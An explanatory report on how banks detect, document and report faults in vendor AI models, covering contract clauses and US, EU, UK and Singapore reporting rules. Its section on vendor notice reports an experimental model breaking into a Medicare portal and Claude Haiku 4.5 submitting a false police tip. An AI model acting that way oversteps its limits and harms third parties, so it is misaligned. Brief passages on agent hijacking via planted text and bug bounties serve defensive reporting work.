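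Security channels accept a narrower range of problems. Anthropic takes security reports through a form on HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws). But its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses", and its bug bounty rules also exclude hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. For these problems, Anthropic provides an email address for safety concerns and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. The address in Anthropic's Transparency Hub differs from the one on HackerOne, so a bank should ask its account manager which one Anthropic's staff read.

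Anthropic's usage policy is broader. According to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, the company invites reports of outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful, by email or through a feedback button. A wrongly closed alert is an inaccurate output, so the policy's wording covers it. The invented bank can't use the button because its software calls the model directly. Two other channels are too specialised. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, and the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* is for jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats.

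OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers some agent failures, including those in which an attacker's text hijacks an agent and makes it leak data. The hijacking has to work at least 50% of the time. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, any account used as a victim must be a test account that belongs to the researcher. These conditions suit laboratory demonstrations better than a real incident at a bank, which involves real customers and may not be reproducible half the time. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a bank that picks the wrong programme should still reach the right people.

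| Observation | Where to send it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Requests fail or time out | Support ticket, after checking the vendor's status page | Few, because support staff handle these every day |
| A flaw in the vendor's systems exposes data | Security form or address | The vendor needs proof that the flaw is in its own systems |
| Planted text takes over an agent | Safety or security channel, and the account team | The attack may not reproduce often enough |
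| The model refuses legitimate work | Support ticket and account team | The vendor may have intended the refusals |
| The agent uses data it had not used before | Account team and safety address | The bank's permissions allowed it |
| The model becomes less accurate | Support ticket and account team | Support staff may blame the bank's prompt |

The last two rows describe the invented bank's problems, and it isn't obvious where to report either of them. No attacker was involved, nobody breached the vendor's systems, and the model did only what the bank's permissions allowed. The bank should send the same report to the support desk, the account team and the safety address, with one reference number and a list of everyone who has received it. Any intermediary should get the report at the same time, because its software may be at fault.

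Even with these routes available, a bank needs a response time in its contract with the vendor. Bug bounties and public safety addresses exist mainly for researchers and ordinary users, and a bank that is losing customers' money needs to know who at the vendor will answer the same day.

### What the report should contain

A good report lets an engineer unfamiliar with the bank find the right requests, see the fault and know what the bank wants. It starts with the model version and the endpoint, including the region and any intermediary, because the same version can behave differently on different platforms. Many vendors also attach an identifier to each response, which may help an engineer find out which server handled the request.

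The time window starts when the bank last confirmed that the system was behaving normally and ends when it first confirmed a change in behaviour. Suppose the invented bank ran its test alerts on 2 and 16 November, which gives a window of 14 days. Its logs show that the agent first queried the customer database on 10 November, and in the bank's tests only the current model made such queries. The update was therefore probably in place by 10 November, which narrows the window to eight days.

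The report should explain the expected behaviour in more detail than the observed behaviour, because the vendor can't guess the bank's rules. For the same reason, it should give the baseline and the ordinary variation alongside each rate.

The most useful item is often a minimal reproduction, the smallest request that shows the fault. The invented bank's staff could run each of the 25 newly missed alerts 20 times on both versions of the model. They would keep the alert with the largest difference, then remove documents and instructions one at a time for as long as the difference remained. The largest of 25 differences is probably partly luck, so they should confirm it with fresh runs. If the current model then misses the alert 18 times out of 20 and the approved version misses it once, an engineer can check that result in minutes.

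A rare fault is much harder to reproduce. The agent queried the customer database 12 times in 1,000 test alerts. If every run had a 1.2% chance of producing a query, an engineer who tried 20 runs would have a 79% chance of seeing none, and would need about 250 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the bank leaves the rate out of its report, the vendor may close the ticket because nobody could reproduce the problem.

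The bank should describe the effects and their severity in plain words, since the vendor doesn't know the bank's severity scale. It should list what staff have ruled out, how they did so, and what they haven't ruled out. It should also set a deadline and ask a specific question, because the vendor could answer "please investigate" by saying only that it has investigated.

The invented bank's report might read as follows.

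| Field | Invented report, 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Summary | Our payment-alert agent is closing more alerts that it should pass on, and has begun to query a customer database. We think a change on your side contributed to both. |
| Version and endpoint | Your general model name, called directly at your European endpoint. We compared it with the pinned version that we approved. Twenty response identifiers attached. |
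| Time window | Normal on 2 November. Changed by 09:42 UTC on 10 November. |
| Expected behaviour | The agent passes on at least 98% of our test alerts and never queries the customer database. |
| Observed behaviour and rate | With identical documents, the approved version missed 20 of 1,000 alerts and the current model missed 34. Two runs of an unchanged system typically differ by about 4. After we edited one procedure, the current model also made 12 database queries. The approved version made none. |
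| Minimal reproduction | One synthetic alert attached. The current model misses it in 17 of 20 runs, the approved version in 1 of 20. |
| Effects | We estimate 7 or 8 more missed alerts a day. From 10 to 17 November, 96 live queries sent 540 customer records to your service. |
| Ruled out | New kinds of fraud do not explain the result, because the test alerts are old. We found no planted instructions. We have run each comparison once and are repeating them. |
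| Our own part | The agent's account had access to the database that it did not need. We have blocked it. |
| Severity | Serious. Customers may have lost money, and records left the bank by a route we had not approved. |
| Action requested | By 20 November, tell us what changed in the weights, serving software, filters or hidden instructions during the window, and whether you kept any of the 540 records. Preserve your technical logs. Keep the approved version available until we have tested a replacement. |

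The report is short enough for a support engineer to read in a few minutes, and it separates the bank's own fault from the vendor's.

Public incident schemes collect different information. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria are meant to help policymakers compare incidents across countries and industries. Like the invented report, it covers what happened, when, which system was involved and how serious the harm was. It has more detail on who was harmed and in which industry, which an engineer mostly doesn't need. A bank could complete it without supplying a baseline rate or a request that reproduces the fault, so the bank needs both documents. It can copy the dates, effects and severity from one to the other.

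### Useful evidence and confidential evidence

The bank often cannot freely share the evidence that would help the vendor most, because a real alert contains names, account numbers and payment references. The vendor may have received the same text when the agent ran, but a support ticket puts it in another system, where different staff can read it and different retention rules apply. In some countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, disclosing customers' information without a valid exception can be an offence under bank secrecy law.

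Zero-retention contracts make it harder for the vendor to investigate a reported problem, because the vendor deletes prompts and outputs once it has handled them. This protects customers but leaves the bank with the only copy. Even without such a contract, a vendor's privacy rules can keep its engineers from reading the relevant exchanges, as happened during Anthropic's 2025 faults.

Lawyers also worry about legal privilege, which keeps a bank's communications with its lawyers out of court and can be lost if the bank shares them. Another worry is that the vendor may become an opponent in a dispute over who pays for the fraud, and the admission about the database permissions would help it. Leaving the admission out would still be a mistake, because the vendor would waste time looking for a way in that the bank already knows it left open. The bank can state the facts in its report and keep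 its lawyers' opinion of who is liable in a separate document.

A detailed report could also help a criminal. Anyone who learned that the agent misses payments to newly opened accounts would know to use new accounts. Anthropic withheld details of its October cases for a similar reason, since a full description would have exposed vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems. Staff should therefore never post such a report on a public forum, even though engineers often answer questions there.

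Banks have three main ways to share evidence without exposing customers: redaction, synthetic reproduction and secure review.

Redaction is the quickest method, but it can remove whatever triggers the fault. Suppose the invented bank's staff black out every name, address and account number in the alert that the current model missed in 18 of 20 runs, and the misses fall to 4. The redacted alert no longer demonstrates the fault well, although the drop shows that something in the removed text affects the result. Redaction can also leave a customer identifiable, because a payment of £41,873.20 at a known time may reveal who they are even without a name.

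To make a synthetic reproduction, staff write an invented alert with the same structure as the real one. They replace each real name with an invented one, used consistently, and keep the account age and payment size roughly the same. If the current model misses this version in 17 of 20 runs, the substitution has preserved the fault. The vendor can share the invented alert freely and add it to its own tests, which it could not do with a real alert.

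One synthetic alert can't show that the overall miss rate has risen. The bank would need a synthetic test set for that, and would have to check that the set shows the same rise as the real alerts. If the two versions missed 20 and 22 of 1,000 synthetic alerts, the set would no longer demonstrate the problem. The bank can instead send only the counts for its real alerts, though the vendor then has to trust that they are correct.

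In a secure review, the vendor's engineers look at the real records on the bank's own computers, under supervision and without taking copies. They can see the complete records but can't use most of their internal tools, and the lawyers on both sides may need weeks to agree the terms. A secure review is worthwhile when the fault is serious and doesn't appear when synthetic data replaces the real records. Otherwise the bank should begin with a synthetic alert and the overall counts, which it can send the same day.

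### Contract terms that make reporting work

A bank should arrange how to reach the vendor's engineers before an incident occurs. The contract should specify who will respond, what they must disclose and how long the old version of the system will stay available.

| Clause | What the bank should ask for | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of changes to weights, serving software, filters and default settings, and same-day notice of emergency changes | The clause covers only "material" changes, and the vendor decides which are material |
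| Incident contacts | Named contacts on both sides, available at all hours, with a response time for each severity level | The promise covers an acknowledgement and nothing more |
| Log access | Response identifiers, the dates of changes that affected the bank's requests, and a duty to preserve logs on request | The vendor deletes the logs before the bank notices the fault |
| Cooperation | Help from an engineer, a written explanation of the cause, and permission to share it with supervisors and auditors | A confidentiality clause prevents the bank from using the explanation |
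| Exit | Continued access to the approved version while the bank tests a replacement, and the right to leave without penalty after a serious unresolved fault | The bank has the right to leave but nowhere to go |

The word "material" causes the most trouble. A vendor might sincerely consider a move to new chips immaterial, while the bank finds that its agent now misses more fraud. The bank could propose a measurable definition, such as any change that moves results on an agreed set of tests by more than a stated amount. Vendors have reason to resist this because they can't run every customer's tests before each update. A more realistic compromise is for the vendor to publish a dated list of all changes and leave each customer to test the effects. With such a list, the invented bank would have known where to look between 2 and 10 November.

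If the bank buys the system through an intermediary, each clause needs to be in both the bank's contract with the intermediary and the intermediary's contract with the vendor, because the intermediary can't promise the bank notice that the vendor hasn't promised to give. The bank should therefore ask to see the commitments the intermediary has obtained from the vendor, and require the intermediary to forward incident reports within a fixed time, such as one working day. It should also ask for permission to contact the vendor directly.

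The bank should test its vendor contacts, perhaps twice a year, by sending a harmless report and timing the reply. A contract signed two years ago may name somebody who has left.

### What small banks can obtain

A small bank will rarely persuade a large vendor to change its standard contract, but it can choose between standard contracts, which differ enough on notice periods and pinned versions to affect the choice. It may also have more influence over an intermediary, such as a software firm that sells fraud screening to two hundred small banks. That firm has a strong interest in keeping those banks as customers, and may itself be an important customer of the vendor.

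Small banks can also negotiate together. A trade association could draft a standard clause requiring vendors to give notice of changes, and a vendor that has accepted it for one member has less reason to refuse it for the next. Vendors may still refuse every bank, but asking together adds little to each bank's legal costs.

Any bank can use a pinned version where one exists, record response identifiers, restrict an agent's database access and keep a manual fallback without anyone's permission. Customers of any size can use the public reporting addresses. A small bank's report may get less attention than a large bank's, so a clean reproduction of the fault is more valuable, because an engineer can confirm the fault without first deciding how much the customer matters.

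If a small bank can't get a reliable contact, a pinned version or notice of changes, it should limit what it allows the system to do. An agent that recommends decisions to an investigator is tolerable in that situation, but one that closes alerts by itself is much harder to justify.

### When the vendor has to give notice

Banks also need prompt reports from vendors when a model they use develops a fault, or when a vendor's agent enters the website of a bank that is not a customer. Two cases from 2026 illustrate the second situation, and in both the notice arrived nearly three months after the event.

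In June, OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI asked the model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. Gibson reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

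In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description in an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

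| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| The vendor found out | By 12 August | 28 September |
| The vendor gave notice | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time to find out | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Time from finding out to giving notice | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The Australian prime minister complained about how long disclosure took (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They were right to include detection, because the notice would still have been 72 days late if Anthropic had called the police on the day it found the tip. Most of OpenAI's delay also seems to have come before it knew about the incident. A deadline that starts when the vendor discovers an incident would therefore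 have shortened only the smaller part of each delay.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI waited after it found out because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting has some merit, because an early notice may be wrong, and an organisation that receives several false alarms may stop reading the notices.

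The Medicare case, however, weighs against waiting. Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed, so an attacker could apparently have found and used it all summer, including the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about it and the agency didn't. The extra time did not make the notice accurate either. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but in its public statement 18 days later, as quoted by Gibson, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. That notice would have misled an agency deciding whether to change its passwords.

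A two-stage notice would have worked better. In the first stage, the vendor tells the organisation what it knows, how sure it is and what to secure immediately. In the second, it sends corrections as the investigation continues. A bank should do the same when it reports to a vendor, so the invented report includes a note that the comparisons are still running.

Some of the delay occurred at the agency that received the report. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Information Age reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later, shortly before a weekend. The message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence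 in its email.

A bank could easily lose a notice in the same way. It should give each vendor a contact who answers at any hour, and publish a security email address that someone checks even at weekends. Anthropic lists its own security contact in a small text file at a standard location on its website, with an expiry date so readers can tell whether it is current. A bank can do the same in an afternoon. It should also tell the people who read the inbox that a message from an AI company about an agent's behaviour may be genuine, because it will probably look like phishing at first.

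Neither case involved a customer using the vendor's product, so they don't show how quickly a vendor would tell a bank about a fault in a model the bank had bought. But they show that giving notice is now a large task, as OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that the company had already conceded that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour in training, testing and use.

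That concession followed a Reuters story about an incident involving a German wiki. OpenAI then promised a disclosure framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Faster internal reporting should help shorten the weeks between discovery and notice. A bank would still be wise to put its own notice period in the contract, since a vendor can revise a voluntary framework at any time.

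### Sharing among banks

Several banks may notice the same change before the vendor confirms it, and their combined results can be much stronger evidence than any one bank's. Suppose a small bank has only 200 test alerts, and its misses rise from 4 to 7. If its results vary as the invented bank's do, two runs of an unchanged system would typically differ by about 1.8 misses, so a rise of 3 is weak evidence of a change. If ten such banks all see the same rise, their total goes from 40 to 70. The typical difference in the total is only about 5.7, because independent variations partly cancel out, so a rise of 30 is strong evidence of a change.

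This works only if the banks use the same model version and their results vary independently. Banks whose requests go to the same busy servers may all get poor results on the same day, so the banks should share the platform, region and dates along with the counts.

Banks also have to share results that show no change. Chance alone will produce a few false alarms among fifty banks, as it will among twenty measures at one bank. If only the banks with false alarms report their results, they will seem to confirm one another. A simple monthly return from every member, whatever its result, avoids this.

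Banks already have organisations that could run such a scheme. For example, financial firms exchange warnings about cyber threats through a membership body, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). Security teams commonly label what they share under the Traffic Light Protocol, which ranges from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). A bank could share the date and size of a change widely but put a stricter label on the types of payment its agent misses.

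These arrangements were built for attacks. When a model becomes less accurate, there is no attacker to identify and no malicious file or suspicious address to share. The people who notice the problem may work in model risk or fraud and have no access to the security team's channels. An industry body would need to give these people access and agree a common form. The form could start with the fields in the invented report, without the customer details and the requests to the vendor.

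Competition law restricts what rival banks may tell each other, so members should share facts about faults and leave out prices, negotiations and plans to change supplier. Some vendor contracts may also forbid customers to publish or share test results. A bank should have that restriction removed before signing, or at least obtain an exception for security and reliability problems. Otherwise, only the vendor can discover that all of its customers are reporting the same problem.

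## Legal duties to report and what supervisors expect

A bank's duty to report a fault to the authorities usually depends on the fault's effects, such as an outage or a leak of customer data, and rarely on whether AI caused it. The invented bank has to check its two findings separately because the extra missed alerts and the 540 customer records that reached the vendor can fall under different rules.

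### Does American guidance require banks to monitor these systems?

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known by its letter number, SR 26-2. It acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code and data, but still counts ongoing monitoring of vendors' models as sound practice. A bank should check that such a model is accurate, fit for purpose and reliable.

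A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". At the invented bank, the software that raises payment alerts would be in scope if it uses a statistical model, but the agent that closes those alerts would not. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A bank could argue that it has no duty to monitor its agent. The agencies chose to exclude such agents from the guidance, so the passage on vendors' models doesn't apply. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this exclusion among the main changes from the 2011 guidance. Even for models in scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

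According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Another footnote states that the agencies can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The bank is right that SR 26-2 doesn't oblige anyone to monitor an agent. But the guidance doesn't oblige anyone to monitor a credit model either, so excluding agents from it can't have removed a duty that came from elsewhere. Federal safety and soundness standards call for internal controls suited to a bank's size and risks, and the agencies' information security standards call for oversight of service providers. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks.

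The exclusion leaves banks and examiners without an agreed description of good monitoring for agents, so a bank can more easily defend a weak programme, and an examiner will find it harder to show that the programme is unsafe. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the exclusion, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

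### The 36-hour rule

Since 2022, an American bank has had to notify its main federal regulator of a serious computer incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. In July 2026 the regulators promised, in an unenforceable memo, to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the regulators' own systems, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026).

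The rule has two tests, and the bank has to notify only if the event meets both.

1. The event is a computer-security incident, meaning that it actually harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it.
2. The incident has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's work, or is reasonably likely to. The rule covers service to a material portion of customers, business lines whose failure would cause a material loss, and operations whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability.

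A misbehaving model can meet the first test even if no attacker is involved. When the agencies adopted the rule, they listed a failed system upgrade that caused widespread outages as an example of a notifiable incident. An AI agent that deleted payment records would harm the records' integrity and availability, regardless of why the deletion happened.

The invented bank's customer records are also a fairly strong case. Information reached a vendor by a route the bank had not approved, which looks like actual harm to confidentiality. The bank could argue that the vendor already handled its data under contract, so nobody unauthorised saw the records. That argument is weaker if the contract does not cover this kind of data or if the vendor kept it.

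The missed alerts are harder to classify, but a fall in accuracy alone probably fails the first test. The system stored the agent's decisions accurately, even when they were wrong, and nobody would report a computer-security incident because a human investigator had closed the wrong alert. However, a wrongly closed alert does leave a false entry in the bank's system, which someone could call a loss of integrity, and no agency appears to have settled the point for AI.

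Neither finding is likely to meet the second test. Seven or eight extra misses among 2,000 daily alerts do not materially disrupt a bank, and neither do 540 leaked records at a bank of any size. That could change if the fault forced the bank to switch the agent off and the resulting backlog delayed a large share of customers' payments for days.

The 36 hours start when the bank determines that both tests are met, so a bank that spends several days investigating is not automatically late. Under separate federal guidance on customer information, a bank should notify its regulator as soon as possible if someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, such as a name together with an account number. That guidance has no threshold for disruption, so it fits the hypothetical leak better than the 36-hour rule does.

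### Is a model vendor a bank service provider?

Under the same rule, a bank service provider must notify each affected bank as soon as possible after determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded its services to that bank for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to do so. The provider doesn't have to notify the regulator, and the 36-hour limit doesn't apply to it.

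Whether a model vendor owes this duty depends on the Bank Service Company Act. The Act covers services such as posting cheques, bookkeeping and similar clerical work for a bank, as well as some activities that regulators treat as closely related to banking, including processing financial data. An agent that sorts payment alerts does this kind of work by sending each alert to the vendor's computers.

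The vendor can argue that it sells everybody the same general-purpose service, which takes in text and produces more text, and that the bank turns this into fraud screening by supplying the instructions, tools and permissions. On that view, the vendor is no more a bank service provider than the maker of a word processor is. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a word processor, the service runs on the vendor's computers and receives the bank's transactions all day.

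An intermediary that sells a finished fraud-screening product to banks is probably a bank service provider. It is an open question whether a vendor that sells only access to a model is one too, and a bank shouldn't count on winning that argument during an incident.

Winning that argument might not help the bank much. OpenAI's two disruptions on 25 July 2026 lasted about 50 and 34 minutes, well short of the rule's four-hour threshold. If a vendor's update quietly made a model less accurate, the vendor could deny that any computer-security incident had happened. Anthropic's corrupted-output fault of 2025 fits the rule better, because its servers inserted absurd tokens into answers for about a week, but the vendor would still have to decide that the service to a particular bank was materially degraded. The bank therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to report problems whether or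 not they meet the rule's definitions.

### What examiners ask

Examiners can ask about a fault in an AI system even if no notification rule covers it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. Two new documents added to these tools in late 2026.

On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state regulators, released its AI Supervisory Framework. The framework helps state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed non-bank financial firms, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). It also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's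 *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Many of these are small, so the state framework covers banks that fall outside SR 26-2 because of both their size and the kind of AI they use. But the framework is a resource for examiners rather than a rule, and it sets no new deadline for banks to report faults.

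The OCC (2026) published the federal counterpart on 4 November, a framework aimed mainly at the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 leaves out. It uses the term "super intelligence" for this technology, in line with a recent executive order. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the model. A simple agent that can initiate transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

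Several of its components match the invented bank's problems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them:

- **Permitted use:** before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document which data and systems an agent can access. The invented bank's agent had copied permissions that nobody had reviewed.
- **Performance monitoring:** a bank may watch average performance and also rare events that could cause material harm, such as 12 database queries in 1,000 test runs.
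- **Model risk:** a bank may adapt how often it validates a system to the system's reliance on continuously updated models from third parties.
- **Reporting:** internal reports may include incidents and significant changes, and notices required by law or contract could apply to AI.

The framework deliberately repeats "may" because it sets no expectations for banks. Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks nevertheless typically comply closely with such guidance. Doing so is prudent because an examiner who has read the framework will probably ask how the bank monitors its agents. If customers have lost money, the lack of a requirement is a poor justification for not having monitored the agents.

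Supervisors were already asking such questions before the framework appeared. In October, Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models. The regulators asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, use agents in cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. Schroeder adds that the regulators have asked what limits banks place on these systems and how banks monitor them. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

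The October report relied on unnamed sources and described inquiries rather than new rules. The questions it published are mostly about control and recovery. A bank could answer all of them well and still have no way to tell its vendor that a model had become less accurate.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

European Union law is more demanding. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It requires them to record every ICT-related incident, meaning an unplanned event that compromises the security of their information systems and harms their data or services. They must report the major ones to their financial supervisor in three stages:

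1. An initial notification within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has 4 hours from the classification.
2. An intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification.
3. A final report within a month of the intermediate one, with the root cause.

If a major incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell those customers without undue delay.

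An incident is normally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of six thresholds. The thresholds cover the customers and transactions affected, reputation, duration, the number of EU countries involved, data losses, and costs above €100,000. A successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses can be enough without crossing a second threshold.

The invented bank's estimated losses are far below the cost threshold. If one in ten of the extra missed alerts is a fraud costing £3,000, the update costs about £2,250 a day, or £18,000 from 10 to 17 November. But the incident lasted more than 24 hours, so it crosses the duration threshold. The leaked records could cross the data threshold if the vendor counts as an unauthorised recipient and the leak affects the bank's ability to meet its legal obligations.

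An EU bank might therefore have to report the same facts that an American bank could probably leave out of its 36-hour notices, mainly because the thresholds differ. The American rule requires material disruption of the bank, while a long-running leak can be major under DORA even when every payment goes through on time. Whether fraud screening counts as a critical service is still a judgement, and a bank that decides not to report should write down its reasons.

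DORA also avoids the American argument over who counts as a service provider by defining ICT services broadly, as digital and data services supplied through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted model easily fits that definition. The bank's contract must require the provider to help during an incident related to its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. When the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the provider to give notice of developments that could materially affect its performance, grant audit rights, and allow a transition period on exit.

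These provisions give a European bank a strong negotiating position, since it can say that the law forbids it to sign without them. They don't require the vendor to report a behaviour change to any authority, and "materially" is as open to dispute here as in any other notice clause.

### Article 26(5) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to tell a supplier about an AI system's behaviour. Under Article 26(5), a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the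 authorities.

Financial institutions whose internal governance is already regulated by EU financial law fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with that law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so the better reading is that a bank must still inform the provider and the authorities about risks and serious incidents. Otherwise a bank could satisfy the article by following its governance rules, without ever telling the provider that its system was dangerous.

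None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter most in finance, which are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance.

The article probably won't cover the invented agent even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, so an agent that wrongly refuses loans could be high-risk. But that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and screening payments for fraud doesn't appear elsewhere on the list, so an agent that does this probably isn't high-risk, even if its mistakes let criminals empty accounts.

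Even for a credit agent, the report may not reach the model vendor. The provider under Article 26(5) is whoever developed the AI system and put it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit agent on a supplied model is likely to be both provider and deployer, so it would be informing itself. If it buys a finished product, the provider is the software firm. The article doesn't require anyone to inform the company that trained the model in either case, so the bank still has to rely on its contract.

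### Britain and Singapore

British firms have a broad duty to be open with their regulators. Firms must notify the FCA immediately of anything that could both damage their ability to serve customers adequately and seriously harm a customer. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has a similar requirement. Neither requirement is limited to computer incidents, so a bank cannot avoid notifying by arguing that a less accurate model is not a security problem. In December 2024 both regulators proposed requiring more detailed incident reports, submitted in stages. A bank should check whether these requirements have taken effect before it relies on the general duty.

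The critical third parties that the Treasury has designated must themselves report serious incidents to the regulators and to the affected firms. A bank that uses a model through one of the four designated providers could therefore receive a notice that it would not get if it bought directly from a model developer.

Singapore's deadline is the shortest. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, requires a bank to notify it within one hour of discovering a relevant incident and to send an analysis of the root cause and impact within 14 days. A relevant incident is a malfunction of a critical system or a security breach that has a severe and widespread effect on operations or materially affects service to customers. An hour is too short to compare model versions, so the bank has to decide whether to notify based on effects alone.

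### What model developers must report

Model developers have separate duties, under laws written mainly with catastrophes in mind.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer |
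| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, with a definition similar to California's |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, applying since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property |

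California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Neither a missed £3,000 fraud nor the invented bank's combined losses come close to this. The vendor could therefore receive the bank's report, confirm the fault and correct it without having to notify any of these authorities.

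A bank can approach two of the authorities itself. California must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, though the same high threshold applies. In the EU, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. The invented bank could use this route if the vendor had withheld documentation that the Act requires, but not merely because the model had become worse at screening alerts.

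New York's arrangement may be the most useful for banks, because the department that will receive developers' reports also supervises banks and insurers. Its staff could connect a vendor's incident with odd behaviour in a bank's AI system, but only if the department received reports of both. That is unlikely for ordinary faults, because the threshold for developers to report is high.

### One fault, many deadlines

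Suppose the invented bank's staff discovered at noon on Monday 16 November that customer records were going to the vendor, and managers judged the incident serious at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The table shows each regime's deadlines based on those two times. A real bank would face only the rules of the countries where it operates, and only if the incident met their thresholds.

| Deadline | Duty | Does the invented fault trigger it? |
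|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Britain: notify the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority | Possibly, if customers could suffer serious losses |
| Mon 16 Nov, 1 p.m. | Singapore: notify the central bank | Probably not, because services continue |
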